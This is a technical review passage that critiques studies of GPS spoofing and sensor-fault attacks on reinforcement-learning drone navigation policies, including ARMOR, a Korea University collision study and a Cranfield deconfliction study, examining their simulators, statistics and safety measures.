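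Shifting the scan by 5 m in software would correct the distance to the wall, but could not add surfaces that are hidden from the sensor's position on the desk. Either the sensor has to move with the drone, or the rig has to replace the sensor's data with ray casting from the simulated position. Ray casting is probably better for the user's purpose of detecting obstacles and docking while keeping PX4's simulated position. The real sensor is still useful for testing whether its driver and the onboard computer keep up with the data.

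Simulating input to a GPS receiver is easier because it only receives signals, all through one antenna socket. A signal generator cabled to that socket can make it report any position on Earth. A LiDAR sends out its own pulses in thousands of directions and times each return, so a test rig would have to detect every pulse and send back a reply from the right direction, with the right brightness and delay. Placing a point to within 10 cm requires a delay accurate to less than a billionth of a second. Timing randomization and fingerprinting would obstruct a tester as much as an attacker, unless the manufacturer supplied the timing.

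Recordings are less useful for LiDAR than for a spoofed GPS receiver, whose output does not depend on the drone's movement. A LiDAR under attack still measures real surfaces wherever the attacker's laser does not reach, and those distances have to change as the drone flies. A more workable test would use ray casting for the whole scene and apply errors measured on the real sensor only to the beams an attacker could reach.

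## A learned obstacle-avoidance policy given a false position

In *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV*, Jung, Hong and Yoon (2025) of Korea University tested a learned obstacle-avoidance policy on a simulated drone. They gave the drone correct depth images but a false position, and it flew into obstacles. They knew of no earlier study that had caused a collision in this way.

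### One network for the obstacle and the goal

The policy must fly the drone to a set target without a map. It receives a depth image, in which each pixel is a distance, along with the distance and direction to the target. The image passes through convolutional layers, which pick out patterns such as edges. A later layer combines the result with the target's distance and direction, and the network outputs a speed and a turn. Jung and colleagues trained the policy by reinforcement learning in AirSim, a drone simulator that runs on the Unreal game engine.

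The software calculates the two goal inputs from the autopilot's estimate of the drone's position:

distance = ‖target − position‖

direction = bearing from position to target − drone's heading

A false GPS position that gets into the estimate therefore changes both goal inputs and leaves the image correct.

This design is common. Dutta and colleagues compress a depth image of 20,736 pixels into 128 numbers before joining it to the goal data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Autonomous Decision-Making for Cooperative UAVs* (2025) describes a search-and-rescue drone whose network expands the goal's range and bearing, plus a few other values, into 128 numbers, the same number it uses for the depth image. Designers process the goal data separately because a handful of values could otherwise have too little influence on the network alongside thousands of pixels.

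### Can the goal outweigh the obstacle?

Jung and colleagues argue that this structure is inherently vulnerable. The same network avoids obstacles and steers toward the goal, so the same image can produce different commands depending on where the goal appears to be, even when an obstacle is very close. They expect the goal inputs to influence the commands relatively strongly because these inputs enter the network late and directly. GPS is also easier to falsify than a depth image, which would require small, precise changes to many pixels.

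Any navigation policy has to respond differently to different goals. If a tree stands 10 m ahead, the drone should pass it on the left to reach a goal on the left, and on the right to reach one on the right. A false position that moves the apparent goal from one side to the other should change the command without causing a crash. The drone is in danger of crashing only if the goal inputs can outweigh the image at close range. Training may not rule this out, because it usually puts goals where the drone can reach them, so the policy may never have encountered a goal that appears to lie inside an obstacle.

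Jung and colleagues did not measure how strongly each input affects the output. *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation* (He, Nabil and Song, 2020) had already reported such measurements for a similar network, using a method that attributes a share of each output to each input. Over 20 simulated flights, the angle to the goal most influenced steering, while features of the depth image most influenced forward speed. That supports the Korean researchers' argument for steering, but suggests that the image could still slow the drone down. The figures are averages over whole flights, so they don't show what happens in the last few metres before an obstacle.

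Real flights by Dutta and colleagues provide some evidence against the argument. In 18 outdoor flights, their network relied on a visual positioning system that drifted by up to 3 m. In all 18, the drone reached the goal according to the system's position estimate, without a collision. Some of the recorded position tracks appear to run through obstacles that the drone had flown around. The drone stopped an average of 2.27 m from the true goal, compared with 0.81 m in six flights with GPS, so the position error mainly moved the destination. However, ordinary drift is a milder test than an attack, because an attacker can choose the direction of the error.

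### Keeping avoidance separate

Some designs give obstacle avoidance to a separate program that can override the navigation commands. Misyats, Harms and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Safe Reactive Navigation for Multirotors Systems using Control Barrier Functions*, built such a safety filter into PX4. It takes the acceleration that the ordinary control loops request and changes it as little as possible to keep the drone a minimum distance from every obstacle in view. For a single obstacle straight ahead, and with the settings from their flights, the underlying rule is roughly

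v ≤ 1.25 × (r − 0.49 / r)

where v is the speed towards the obstacle in metres per second and r is its distance in metres. The permitted speed falls to zero at 0.7 m. The rule uses neither the drone's position on the map nor its goal, because the sensor measures obstacles relative to the drone.

In a university hallway, a pilot deliberately steered a real drone at obstacles. The filter guided it over and around them and stopped it in front of a wall. This is encouraging, because a false goal could produce a similar stream of bad commands. However, the filter depends on an estimate of velocity. Under the simplified rule, a drone flying at 2 m/s has to start slowing down about 1.9 m from an obstacle. If false GPS data made the estimator report 1 m/s, the filter would not start slowing the drone until it was 1.2 m away. The test did not cover this case because the drone estimated its motion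 from a camera and an IMU.

*SIGN* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separates the two tasks for a different reason. Penalising collisions during training would have discouraged the drone from exploring the narrow indoor spaces it was meant to search, so a second network estimates the probability of a collision from the depth image and the proposed command. If the probability is too high, the software slows the drone or turns it further. In 90 Gazebo flights with PX4, a simple rule steered the drone towards a goal while this safety module corrected the commands. The drone reached the goal without a collision in 87 flights, and late predictions were the main cause of the three failures.

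Neither team tested its design with false GPS data. Even if the avoidance worked perfectly, the drone could fly to the wrong place, or hover in front of a wall because its goal appeared to be on the other side. It could also hit something outside the sensor's field of view.

### Two tests in two simulators

In their unrestricted test, Jung and colleagues could replace the drone's position with any value before the software calculated the policy's goal inputs. The false position did not pass through a state estimator. They also assumed that the attacker knew the network's parameters and could work out the drone's depth camera images. In the published example, the drone hit an obstacle during the attack but reached its target when it was not attacked.

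Some false positions can therefore override a correct image in this particular network. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that the attack would be difficult in practice because the attacker needs to know so much. Earlier work on altered sensor data has the same limitation. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hickling, Aouf and Spencer, 2022) reports an attack that cut a simulated drone's rate of completing an obstacle course from 97% to 35%. Jung and colleagues describe this attack as altering the depth images.

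The second test limited the false positions to changes that PX4 would accept. To find that limit, the team ran PX4 with Gazebo and altered the GPS messages between the simulated sensor and the autopilot. The estimated position moved away from the true one while PX4's filter kept accepting the data. This experiment did not include the learned policy.

The team then returned to AirSim and applied the measured limit to the position the policy received. An obstacle stood 100 m from the start. The target lay 50 m beyond it, directly behind in one version and 30 m to the side in the other. The published paths show a collision in both versions.

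The paper gives two values for the limit in different places, one ten times the other. The larger value looks like a slip, because the plotted PX4 results fit the smaller one, which the team also used in AirSim.

### What the split leaves untested

Jung and colleagues say they modelled the two parts separately because connecting the learned system directly to the GPS spoofing experiment was difficult. As a result, PX4's filter never processed the flight that ended in a collision. A learned policy may brake or turn differently from the controller in the Gazebo flight, so the filter might have rejected the false data partway through, or tolerated more of it than the team allowed.

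The split also left out how false data affects the rest of the autopilot. PX4 carries out speed commands using its velocity estimate, which a false position can also disturb. If the policy requests 2 m/s and the estimate is 0.5 m/s too high, PX4 would fly the drone at 1.5 m/s. In AirSim, only the policy's goal inputs were false, so the simulator presumably carried out each command with the correct velocity. The drone could do better or worse in a combined test.

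Neither simulator included a radio signal or a GPS receiver. The attack requires someone to track the drone's true position precisely, by radar or by eye, which Jung and colleagues call a fundamental limitation. The Texas team needed the same information at White Sands.

The team shows example flights but gives no success rates, with or without an attack. The network of He and colleagues, part of the line of work the Korean design draws on, reached its goal in only about 75% of evaluation flights after training. If the Korean policy were equally unreliable and the attack had no effect, about 19% of paired flights (0.25 × 0.75) would still show a crash with the attack and a success without it. A course with one obstacle is probably easier than the one He and colleagues used, and the team shows more than one pair, so chance is unlikely to explain all the crashes. But the examples are not enough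 to tell whether the attack works nearly every time or only occasionally.

The parts could in principle have been connected. According to PX4's *AirSim Simulation*, AirSim can run with PX4 in SITL or HITL, although volunteers maintain the connection and it may not work with current versions. In 2020, he and colleagues had already used Gazebo instead, retraining their network with PX4 in the loop. They then flew it on a real drone whose Pixhawk board supplied the position and velocity. The drone avoided a large tree and reached a goal about 35 m behind it. Altering the GPS messages in a simulation like theirs would let the filter, the policy and the aircraft react to one another.

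He and colleagues also flew the same drone with a conventional avoidance planner for PX4, and it reached the goal too. Running both systems with the same false positions would test the central claim of the Korean study. If only the learned policy crashed, that would be good evidence against combining obstacles and goals in one network, but if both crashed, the problem would lie at least partly elsewhere. Jung and colleagues only compared their own policy's performance with and without an attack.

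### Later tests and a defence

No direct replication seems to have appeared by late 2026. The closest later work, *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (Panda, 2026), put a learned policy, a Kalman filter and a simulated quadrotor in one closed loop. False satellite positions entered before the filter, so every later part of the system could react to them.

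Without an attack, the drone completed about 98% of its missions. Three simpler kinds of false data reduced this to 45–67%. An automated search for false data that would do more damage while appearing normal to the filter found two attacks that cut the success rate to 28–29%. Detectors that monitored the filter did little better than chance against these two attacks. These results are much stronger statistical evidence than a few example flights, and they suggest that a plausibility check alone may not protect a learned policy.

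The study does not test the Korean argument, however, because Panda's policy has no depth camera. The software calculates the direction and distance of the nearest obstacle from the drone's estimated position, so a 3 m position error shifts both the goal and the obstacle by 3 m. The drone may therefore crash because it is avoiding the wrong place, rather than because the goal outweighs a correct view of the obstacle. Panda's filter is also simplified and estimates only position and velocity, and the study used neither PX4 nor real hardware.

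Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*, trained policies that keep small drones apart using the GPS positions the drones broadcast to one another. To make the policies robust to false positions, they corrupted the broadcast positions during training. In a crowded simulated airspace, collision rates stayed near zero with corruption levels of up to 35%, lower than for a policy trained without corruption. A drone with a depth camera could instead be trained on false goal positions paired with correct images, with a penalty for every collision.

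## ARMOR: a controller trained on corrupted sensor readings

Corrupted training data can make a policy more robust, but the policy still has to work out which readings are false. In *ARMOR*, Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025) made this easier by giving their controller that information during the first stage of training. They then trained another network to work without it. The finished controller flies the drone at all times, without waiting for a separate program to detect an attack.

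### Training with the answer, then without it

The controller normally receives 12 numbers, which give the drone's position, velocity, attitude and rotation rates in three dimensions each. In the first stage, a network called the teacher encoder also receives "privileged" information that only the simulator has: the sensor under attack, the affected inputs, and the size and duration of the error. One example in the paper is a GPS error of −5 m along one axis. If the position input is 95 m, the true position is 100 m, and the teacher could in principle recover it by subtracting the error.

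The teacher compresses all this into a latent state of 20 numbers, each with a mean μ and a spread σ that expresses uncertainty. Its training minimises the sum of three penalties:

L_teacher = L_recon + L_KL + L_attack

The reconstruction loss, L_recon, is high when a decoder network cannot rebuild the teacher's input from the latent state. L_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, discourages the distribution of latent values from straying far from a standard bell curve. L_attack penalizes predicting the wrong type of attack.

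The flight policy receives only the latent state and learns by reinforcement learning. In words, its reward at each step is

reward = R × exp(−λ × distance to goal) − α × distance moved − β × tilt − γ × (change in command)²

where R, λ, α, β and γ are constants. The reward rises steeply near the goal, and the other terms discourage violent flying.

A real drone has no privileged information, so in the second stage a student encoder replaces the teacher. It receives the 12 ordinary inputs from each of the last 200 time steps, 2,400 numbers in all, and processes them with a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a type designed for sequences. The student learns to imitate the teacher by minimising

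L_student = ‖l − l̄‖² + ‖a(l) − a(l̄)‖² + L_attack

Here l is the student's latent state, l̄ is the teacher's for the same moment, and a(l) and a(l̄) are the policy's commands for each. The second term penalizes differences between the two latent states that would change how the drone flies. The policy stays as it was after the first stage.

Dash and colleagues adapted this teacher–student method from research on four-legged robots whose sensors worked normally. An attack makes the student's task harder because the teacher may have information that is missing from the student's inputs.

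### Where the missing information comes from

To correct a false position, the student needs evidence from other readings or from the drone's recent motion. Suppose the position input moves 3 m north in two seconds while the velocity input stays at 1 m/s. The drone should have moved 2 m, so the student can infer that 1 m of the change is false.

This works only if the velocity is correct. In the paper's example of a GPS attack, only the three position coordinates are false, but at White Sands the false signals also changed the velocity the receiver reported. If the velocity input in the example rose to 1.5 m/s, it would agree with the false position. The drone's attitude is another possible check, because a drone has to tilt to accelerate, but wind also makes it tilt.

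Dash and colleagues trained ARMOR only on gyroscope faults and then tested it on GPS faults, where it reached its goal in 70% of flights. Success fell to 55% when they also corrupted the accelerometer, which supplies the velocity in their model. The accelerometer error oscillated, so the student could have removed much of it by averaging over its history. A steady error in velocity would probably do more harm.

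The student's history may also be too short to cover a whole GPS attack. The June 2025 version of the paper gives the simulation's time step as 0.004 seconds. If the student stores one entry per step, its history covers 0.8 seconds, while the GPS attacks lasted up to 60 seconds. The history could be longer, because the simulator allows a controller to act less often than the physics program updates. But to cover 60 seconds, the student would have to store only one entry every 0.3 seconds, which would be slow for a flight controller.

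Once a constant 5 m error has lasted longer than the history, all 200 stored positions are wrong by the same amount. If the other inputs are correct, the student receives the same input as it would from a drone that really was at those positions, so it must give the same output however well it was trained. The spread σ is also the same, so the policy cannot use it to detect the error. Only an independent measurement of position or a network that carries its memory from one stretch of history to the next could distinguish the two cases, and the paper describes neither.

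ARMOR could still do well against errors that begin suddenly or keep changing, because these leave a trace in recent motion. A tester could find the limit by holding an error constant for longer than the history covers, or by starting the flight with the error already present.

### Faults from RAVAGE

The team generated its faults with RAVAGE, a tool that Dash and Pattabiraman (2025) built to add errors to the sensor readings of drones and ground robots. Before that, researchers each wrote their own code for this, which made results hard to reproduce and, according to Dash and Pattabiraman, sometimes led to questionable claims. They tested RAVAGE on three simulated and three real vehicles, and over 75% of the attacks ended in a crash or a failed mission. Like the false messages in Gazebo, RAVAGE's faults involve no radio signal.

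The ARMOR tests ran in gym-pybullet-drones, a simulator designed for reinforcement learning. Panerati, Zheng and colleagues (2021) explain in *Learning to Fly* that the simulator passes the drone's position, attitude and velocity to the controller straight from the physics calculation. The standard set-up has no GPS receiver or Kalman filter. Dash and colleagues do not describe adding either, so the false data probably entered at the state estimate or the policy's observation.

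ARMOR was compared with three other controllers. The first was a plain policy with no encoder, which took the 12 inputs directly. The second was a hybrid that combined a learned policy with a conventional controller. The third used robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), a method from *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017).

RARL alternates between training two networks. One learns a task and the other, the adversary, learns to make it fail, so any reward one gains the other loses. Pinto and colleagues' adversary applied physical forces to simulated walking and swimming robots, while Dash and colleagues' adversary injected sensor faults instead. Pinto and colleagues warn that an adversary with too much force makes learning unstable, so RARL's results depend on the adversary's strength. The ARMOR paper does not report how strong its adversary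 was, so it is hard to judge whether RARL performed as well as it could.

The GPS results were:

| GPS test | Controller | Reached goal | Crashed | Average drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | Plain policy | 0% | 100% | not given |
| Main test | Hybrid | 40% | 50% | 6.2 m |
| Main test | RARL | 82% | 0% | 0.1 m |
| Main test | ARMOR | 87% | 0% | 0.1 m |
| Slowly growing errors | Hybrid | 58.5% | 22% | 9.1 m |
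| Slowly growing errors | RARL | 63.2% | 18.4% | 7.4 m |
| Slowly growing errors | ARMOR | 80.7% | 0% | 3.2 m |
| Trained only on gyroscope faults | RARL | 5% | 70% | 6.5 m |
| Trained only on gyroscope faults | ARMOR | 70% | 5% | 0.6 m |

Across attacks on five kinds of sensor, ARMOR averaged 88% success and RARL 83%. The first version of the paper called the two "comparable", while the later version calls ARMOR more effective based on the same figures. The earlier wording seems fairer. The paper does not report the number of test flights, but with 100 per controller, the five-point gap would be about one standard error. The lead under slowly growing errors would be nearly three standard errors, and 70% against 5% would be convincing even with 20 flights each.

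Slowly growing errors also increased ARMOR's average drift from 0.1 m to 3.2 m. This is expected given the limited history, because a slowly growing error changes little over the 200 stored steps.

It is less clear why training on gyroscope faults prepared ARMOR for GPS faults. Dash and colleagues credit the latent state, but the student's memory may explain much of the result. A policy that receives only the current readings can't compare a position with earlier motion, whatever faults it trains on. The plain policy had no history, and the paper does not mention one for RARL. A fairer comparison would give a policy the same faults and 200 steps of history but no teacher. If it did as well as ARMOR, the benefit would come from memory, and the privileged information would mainly save training time. ARMOR reached about the same reward as RARL in half as many training steps.

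The group had run this kind of comparison on an earlier system, *SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024). SpecGuard used a learned policy to rescue a vehicle after a separate program had detected an attack, while another program reconstructed the vehicle's state from past data. The full system recovered in 92% of simulated attacks. With the same reconstruction but the vehicle's original controller, it recovered in 46%, and without the reconstruction it also did about half as well as the full system. Both parts therefore mattered in SpecGuard, but ARMOR's results don't show how much each of its parts contributed.

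### A crash at 0.9 m and a success at 5 m

Dash and colleagues count a flight as a crash, and end the simulation, when the drone's state goes outside preset safety bounds, even if the drone hits nothing. The paper describes no obstacles. ARMOR's zero crashes therefore mean that the drone stayed within the bounds, and are little evidence of whether it would have avoided an obstacle such as a tree.

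The paper doesn't give the bounds, and they are hard to infer from the results. The plain policy crashed in every flight of the main GPS test, where it deviated by more than 0.9 m, which the paper calls severe. Yet under slowly growing errors, ARMOR drifted 3.2 m on average and never crashed. A position limit of about 1 m can't explain both results. The plain policy may have broken a different limit, such as one on tilt.

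The units may also be wrong. The June 2025 version says the software scaled all states to between −1 and 1, and it gives the plain policy's deviation as more than 0.9, with no unit. On that scale, 0.9 would be close to the edge of the permitted range, so a crash would make sense. The later version gives the same figure in metres. It also gives some gyroscope test results in metres, although its table gives them in degrees.

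A flight counted as a success if the drone finished within 5 m of its goal. The SpecGuard paper used the same margin to allow for ordinary GPS error, which is reasonable outdoors. In a simulator that supplies exact positions, the only GPS error is what the tester adds, so the margin mostly makes the test easier. During training, the goal was a sphere with a radius of 0.1 m.

The GPS errors ranged from 1 to 20 m. A controller that fully trusted a constant false position but otherwise flew perfectly would miss the goal by the size of the error, so it would pass whenever the error was 5 m or less. If the errors were spread evenly over the range, it would pass on 4/19 of flights, or about 21%, with no resilience. The plain policy's 0% therefore suggests that it lost control rather than flying steadily to the wrong place. A success rate at a 1 m margin would show much more about how well ARMOR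 corrects a false position.

The average drift of 0.1 m is the most impressive figure in the main test and the hardest to reconcile with the others. Drift is the drone's distance from its ideal position during the attack. If the figure is right, ARMOR removed 90% of the effect of a 1 m error and 99.5% of the effect of a 20 m error. But 13% of the flights still failed, all without a crash, so they must have ended more than 5 m from the goal. If the average weights all flights equally, the failed ones drifted by at most about 0.8 m on average (0.1 / 0.13) during the attack. They may have gone wrong after the attack, when drift was no longer measured.

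Some of these flights might have failed even without an attack. The team reports that ARMOR and the plain policy earned similar rewards in normal flight, and that ARMOR matched a conventional controller, but it gives no success rate for flights without false data. If ARMOR normally reached its goal in 90% of flights, the GPS faults would account for only three percentage points of the 13% failure rate.

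### What a rig with real hardware would add

Dash and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one vehicle model in one simulator, and they leave transfer to real drones for later work. They also assume that the attacker cannot corrupt motor commands.

A HITL rig with an autopilot board would not remove the limit to one vehicle, because the aircraft would still be simulated. Changing the aircraft's mass or motors is easier in software. Moving to a PX4 rig would probably mean using a second simulator, such as Gazebo. That would be a useful check in itself, because the standard model in gym-pybullet-drones assumes that motors reach their commanded speed almost instantly, and a policy can come to depend on that.

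The larger gain would come from putting PX4's state estimator between the false GPS reading and the student. The estimator might reject a sudden error, which would make ARMOR's task easier. Or it might accept the error and spread it into the velocity and tilt estimates, which would remove the evidence the student relies on. Even in normal flight, the estimator shifts its position estimate slightly with each GPS reading, and a student trained on exact positions might mistake these corrections for an attack. Researchers could test all of this in SITL, without a board.

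At four bytes per number, the history alone takes up 9.6 KB, about a fifth of the 50 KB of working memory that Hegre and colleagues had for their network. The controller could also be too slow if the LSTM has to process all 200 steps again for every command. Only a test on the board would show whether it runs fast enough.

A tester would first have to determine what the policy controls. The paper lists the policy's outputs as position and attitude commands, which PX4's own loops could carry out, but the paper's first version also defines them as the four rotors' thrusts, which would bypass those loops. The team has published its code, so a tester should be able to check.

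Bench tests cannot replace flight tests, which the group has already run in the SpecGuard study. A real drone with a Pixhawk board flew 20 missions while software added errors to its sensor readings. It recovered in 18 missions and never crashed, and the learned policy increased the processor's load by about 15%. RAVAGE also works on real vehicles, so the team could use it to test ARMOR against the same faults in gym-pybullet-drones, on a board and in flight.

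## The Cranfield study: does general robustness carry over to GPS spoofing?

ARMOR was trained and tested on the same general kind of fault, errors added to sensor readings. A designer who doesn't know what an attack will look like might instead train against the worst inputs a network could receive and hope that the resulting robustness is general. Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025), at Cranfield University, tested this in *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*. They hardened a flight policy against perturbations calculated from a neural network, then gave it false satellite positions, which were not part of its training. It did far better than policies hardened in other ways, several of which did worse than a policy with no hardening.

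### A drone among moving aircraft

The drone has to reach a goal without coming too close to other aircraft, which fly set paths and broadcast their positions and velocities. It gets its own position from satellite navigation. With one other aircraft nearby, the policy receives nine numbers, three for each of these:

- goal's position − drone's position
- aircraft's position − drone's position
- aircraft's velocity

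The policy outputs three settings for a formula that treats the drone like a particle in a stream. The stream runs towards the goal and bends around each aircraft, and the settings control how strongly it bends and in which direction. The formula gives a velocity, and the simulator moves the drone:

new position = old position + velocity × time step

The simulator has no autopilot, GPS receiver or motor model, so a false position goes straight into the policy's observation, and the drone can reverse direction from one step to the next. The printed limit on its climb angle, 5π/9 radians, has no effect because it is 100 degrees, which is steeper than vertical.

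### Perturbations calculated from a network

To make a gradient-based perturbation, the attacker calculates how the loss, a measure of failure, changes with each input to the network. These rates of change form the gradient. The attacker then shifts every input, up to a fixed limit, in whichever direction raises the loss.

Suppose the loss rises by 2 for each unit added to one input and falls by 3 for each unit added to another. If the attacker can change each input by at most 0.5, it adds 0.5 to the first and subtracts 0.5 from the second, and the loss rises by 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5. In a real network these rates change as the inputs change, so Panda and colleagues took ten small steps and recalculated the gradient at each. They calculated it from an ordinary policy instead of the policy they were hardening.

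GPS spoofing can't produce most of these perturbations. If the receiver places the drone 1 m too far east, the goal and the other aircraft both appear 1 m too far west, and the aircraft's velocity stays correct. A gradient-based perturbation can move the goal west and the aircraft east while also changing the velocity. It can also reverse these changes at the next step, whereas a receiver that has locked onto false signals will often stay wrong in the same direction for a while.

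An attacker limited to persistent errors has fewer choices but can do more harm. In *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023) compare the usual training perturbations to a wind that blows hard from one side and, a moment later, from the other. They tested simulated walking robots under perturbations that could change only by a limited amount between steps. One robot with a leading robust policy kept its balance under the usual perturbations but tended to fall to one side under the persistent ones.

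Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, found a similar weakness in two of four simulated driving and rolling tasks. They measured the safety cost, a penalty for entering forbidden areas or speeding, of a policy trained against one attacker. In one task the penalty rose from 4.6 against that attacker to 29.3 against a new one whose perturbations were linked over time. In another it rose from 8.6 to 25.3, and in the other two it hardly changed. The new attacker also had a different aim, so the link over time may not fully explain the increases.

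### Hardening in stages

Panda and colleagues started from a network already trained with a method from Panda and Guo (2024), *Action robust reinforcement learning for air mobility deconfliction against conflict induced spoofing*. In this method, a second network, the adversary, interferes with the policy's commands during training. In the version they chose, each command was a mixture of 90% policy and 10% adversary.

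They then exposed this policy to gradient-based perturbations in 13 stages, raising the limit from 2 to 5 in steps of 0.25. The danger in such a sequence is catastrophic forgetting, where a network learns the latest stage and loses what it learned before. To prevent this, the team monitored the critic, a second network that estimates how much reward the drone will collect from its current situation onwards. After each step, the temporal-difference (TD) error compares that estimate with a slightly better-informed one:

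TD error = reward + γ × next estimate − current estimate

The discount factor γ, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, the critic's current estimate is 10, the drone receives a reward of −1 and the next estimate is 12, the TD error is −1 + 0.9 × 12 − 10 = −0.2, which means the current estimate was slightly too high.

Many steps give many errors, and the team compared their distribution between stages using the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average amount by which the values in one set have to move to turn it into the other. For two sets of equal size, one sorts both and averages the differences. The sets {0, 1, 2} and {1, 1, 4} differ by 1, 0 and 2, so the distance is 1. During each stage, the training adjusted the critic to keep this distance from the previous stage's errors small. (The software squared and scaled the errors first.)

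This comparison ignores where the errors occur. The same errors could move from open air to the space near other aircraft, and the distance would be zero. The critic also had no other training target during these stages, so nothing directly pushed its estimates towards the rewards the drone actually received. Only tests can therefore show whether the method preserves good flying.

The whole adaptation took 2.35 hours on a PC and adds no computation in flight, which would matter on a small autopilot board.

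### What the guarantee assumes

Panda and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee for attacks the policy has never met. In outline,

change in average reward ≤ C × δ + allowance for limited test data and the policy's complexity

where δ is the Wasserstein distance between the TD errors under the new attack and those in the last training stage, and C is a constant that depends on the task. If the new attack surprises the critic in much the same way as the training did, the reward cannot change much.

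The derivation assumes that stronger training perturbations never raise the expected reward, and that a small change in the observation changes the critic's estimate by at most a fixed multiple of that change. The team estimated this multiple from sampled flights and got about 6 for the hardened critic and 0.5 for an ordinary one. But they checked it only without perturbations and with a limit of 0.25, far below the 2 to 5 used in the adaptation.

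One step of the proof appears to apply a general result in the wrong direction. The result is that close situations produce close TD errors, but the proof infers that if two sets of TD errors are close, the situations that produced them must be close too. A drone in open sky and a drone about to hit something can produce the same TD error.

Even if the proof were sound, the guarantee would be of little use in interpreting these experiments, because the team gives no value of δ for either spoofing test. The argument that general robustness carries over to GPS spoofing therefore depends on the flights.

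### Reaching the goal with a false position

In the first test, the drone's reported position was wrong by a constant amount throughout the flight. Each policy flew 100 episodes at each of several traffic densities, and an episode counted as a success if the drone reached its goal within 500 steps.

The adapted policy succeeded in 99–100% of episodes. The best robust baseline, trained with an adversary that sometimes took over the controls, succeeded in about 20–24%, and the other three robust baselines almost never succeeded. One of those three had been trained in much the same way as the adapted policy's starting point, which suggests that the staged adaptation contributed to the adapted policy's success. The ordinary policy did better than every robust baseline but much worse than the adapted policy.

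That last result is a concern for anyone who plans to certify a controller by testing it only against gradient-based or random perturbations. Robustness to one kind of corruption did not reliably predict robustness to another, and hardening may have made some policies worse.

It may also have hurt performance before any attack began. The paper gives no success rates for flights with correct positions, so the baselines could have been failing even without spoofing. The appendix lists 40 training episodes for one of them in one place and 100 in another. The paper also doesn't give the size of the position error for this test. In two related comparisons it was 0.05 units, on a course about 12.8 units long, and the reward treats a drone within 0.5 units of the goal as having arrived. If the main test used the same value, the error is very unlikely to have made a sound policy fail in three-quarters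 of its flights.

It is also unclear how the adapted policy reached the goal. It has no memory and no second measurement of position, so it cannot detect a constant error, and neither could ARMOR once an error had outlasted its history. If the stream formula also used the false position, the drone would miss the goal by the size of the error. But the formula as printed uses the true position. In that case the stream would still lead to the real goal, and the policy would only have to choose settings that didn't interfere with it.

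A policy whose outputs depended little on its inputs might do well under those conditions, especially since every training flight had the same goal and began in roughly the same place. Replacing the network with three fixed settings and repeating the test would check this. On a real drone, the network and the formula would normally use the same position estimate, so the false position would cause errors in both.

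The attack was not entirely new to the adapted policy either. Its training contained no false positions, but the team compared versions saved at three stages under a constant false position before choosing the one from the stage with a limit of 4. The three performed similarly, so the choice probably made little difference. A stricter test would keep one kind of attack out of both training and selection.

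### Room that was not there

The second attack made the drone appear farther from the nearest aircraft than it was, which requires the attacker to know where both are. Most policies still reached the goal, so instead of comparing arrival rates, Panda and colleagues looked at how long the flights took and how badly the drone misjudged its distance from other aircraft.

The adapted policy needed the fewest steps at every traffic density, with a median up to about 22% below that of the best robust baseline. For the misjudged distance, the team calculated

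clearance gap = smallest perceived distance − smallest true distance

If a drone appears to stay at least 4 units from other aircraft but actually gets as close as 2.5, the gap is 1.5. The adapted policy had the smallest gap at every density.

Panda and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy represents the danger more accurately. That seems unlikely, because the policy has nothing to correct its position with. The attacker creates the gap, and in this test its size depended on how close the drone came to other aircraft. A small gap more probably means the drone kept its distance or passed quickly, which is still a good result.

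Both measures tell us more than whether the drone arrived, but neither shows that a flight was safe. A gap of 0.5 could occur with a true clearance of 1 unit or 10, and a drone can take fewer steps by flying closer to the traffic. The smallest true distance to the traffic in each flight would measure safety directly. A simulator always has this figure, but the paper plots it only for example flights.

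The reward is no substitute for measuring safety directly. As printed, the penalty for entering another aircraft's protected zone is proportional to the distance from the zone's centre, so it is largest at the edge and zero in the middle, though this may be a misprint. Even a sensible reward can mislead. In *TCRL*, an attack raised one policy's reward from 1,120 to 1,244 while its safety cost went from 0 to 141.

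Panda and colleagues warn against treating arrival within 500 steps as a measure of safety. They also report conflicts, meaning close approaches to other aircraft, in a smaller comparison with eight aircraft and a constant false position. The adapted policy had fewer conflicts than the policy it started from, and the number varied less between flights. The comparison did not include the ordinary policy or the other baselines.

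The first version of the study, *Curriculum-Guided Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for Secure UAV Deconfliction under Observation-Space Attacks* (Panda, Perrusquía and Guo, 2025), led with over 30% fewer conflicts and up to 15% more reward than standard and robust baselines. The revision leads with arrival rates, which are more dramatic but are a weaker measure of safety.

Zongo and colleagues, whose policies also keep small drones apart, used better safety measures. Over 100 simulated episodes, they recorded the smallest separation between drones and counted close encounters, in which drones came within 100 m of each other. However, they tested on the same kind of gradient-based perturbation that they had used in training. Each observation also had a fixed chance of being false, independent of the previous one. Their robust policy still had almost no close encounters when 35% of observations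 were false, but a spoofer who had captured a receiver would corrupt nearly all of them. At 95%, the robust policy averaged roughly 5 close encounters per episode and the ordinary one about 18, so the training still helped, but the airspace was no longer safe.

Panda and colleagues limit their conclusions to their simulator and the two attacks they tested, and they note that the comparison depends on how they built and trained the baselines. They leave other sensors, other ways of adapting a policy, and independently trained copies of the networks to later work. The copies matter because 100 flights with one network show only how reliable that network is, but a second training run of the same method could produce a different result.

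Moving the study to a PX4 simulation should be fairly easy, since the stream formula already produces a velocity that PX4 could carry out. The drone would then need time to turn, so if an aircraft seemed farther away than it was, the drone could react too late and collide with it. The Cranfield simulator would never show such a collision because it lets the drone change direction instantly.

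## Corruption from inside the software

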